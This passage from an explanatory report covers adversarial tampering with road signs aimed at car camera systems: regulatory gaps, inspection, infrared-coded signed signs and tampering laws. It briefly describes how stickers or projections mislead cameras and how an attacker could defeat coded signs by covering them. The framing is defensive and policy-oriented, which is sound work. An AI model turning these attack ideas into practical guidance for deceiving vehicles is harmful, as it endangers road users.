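Recent changes have not filled this gap. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 155* records an amendment, in force since January 2024, that improved the regulation's explanations and examples of spoofing threats. Proposals from spring 2026 cover vehicles built in several stages, low-risk equipment, and companies that operate automated vehicles remotely. The threats listed in the remote-operation proposal include false messages and malicious code, but not altered signs.

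The EU's AI Act of 2024 lists adversarial examples among the threats that high-risk AI systems must address. These requirements do not apply directly to cars, but the European Commission must take them into account when it writes future vehicle rules. Those rules could therefore include a test with altered signs. The current approval test for ISA excludes vandalised signs.

### The signs themselves

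Road authorities can remove an altered sign, which protects every car regardless of its software. Inspectors normally look for damage, dirt, obstruction and poor reflectivity at night. A sign with a small sticker on it may pass all these checks and still be misread. Connected cars could help inspectors decide which signs to examine closely by reporting places where the camera's reading repeatedly differs from the mapped speed limit. These reports would be especially useful if only one make of car is affected.

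*Reliable Smart Road Signs* (Sayin, Lin and colleagues, 2019) proposes adding machine-readable codes to signs, for example in ink visible only in infrared. Error correction, which adds redundant information, would let a car recover the message even if part of the code were damaged or altered. But an attacker could cover the code with a different valid one, and drivers would not notice a change to an infrared code. A digital signature tied to the sign's location could let cars reject codes that were forged or copied from other signs. Until all signs had codes, cars would still have to accept signs without one, so an attacker could avoid the check by covering the code.

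Tampering with signs is already illegal in many places, whether or not the target is a camera. In England and Wales, intentionally interfering with a traffic sign where this is obviously dangerous is punishable by up to seven years in prison. California prohibits attaching anything to an official sign without authority, which covers stickers. It also prohibits displaying imitation signs in view of a highway, which could cover some posters and projections. A ban on imitations applies less clearly to an advertisement that a car recognises as a sign but people do not.
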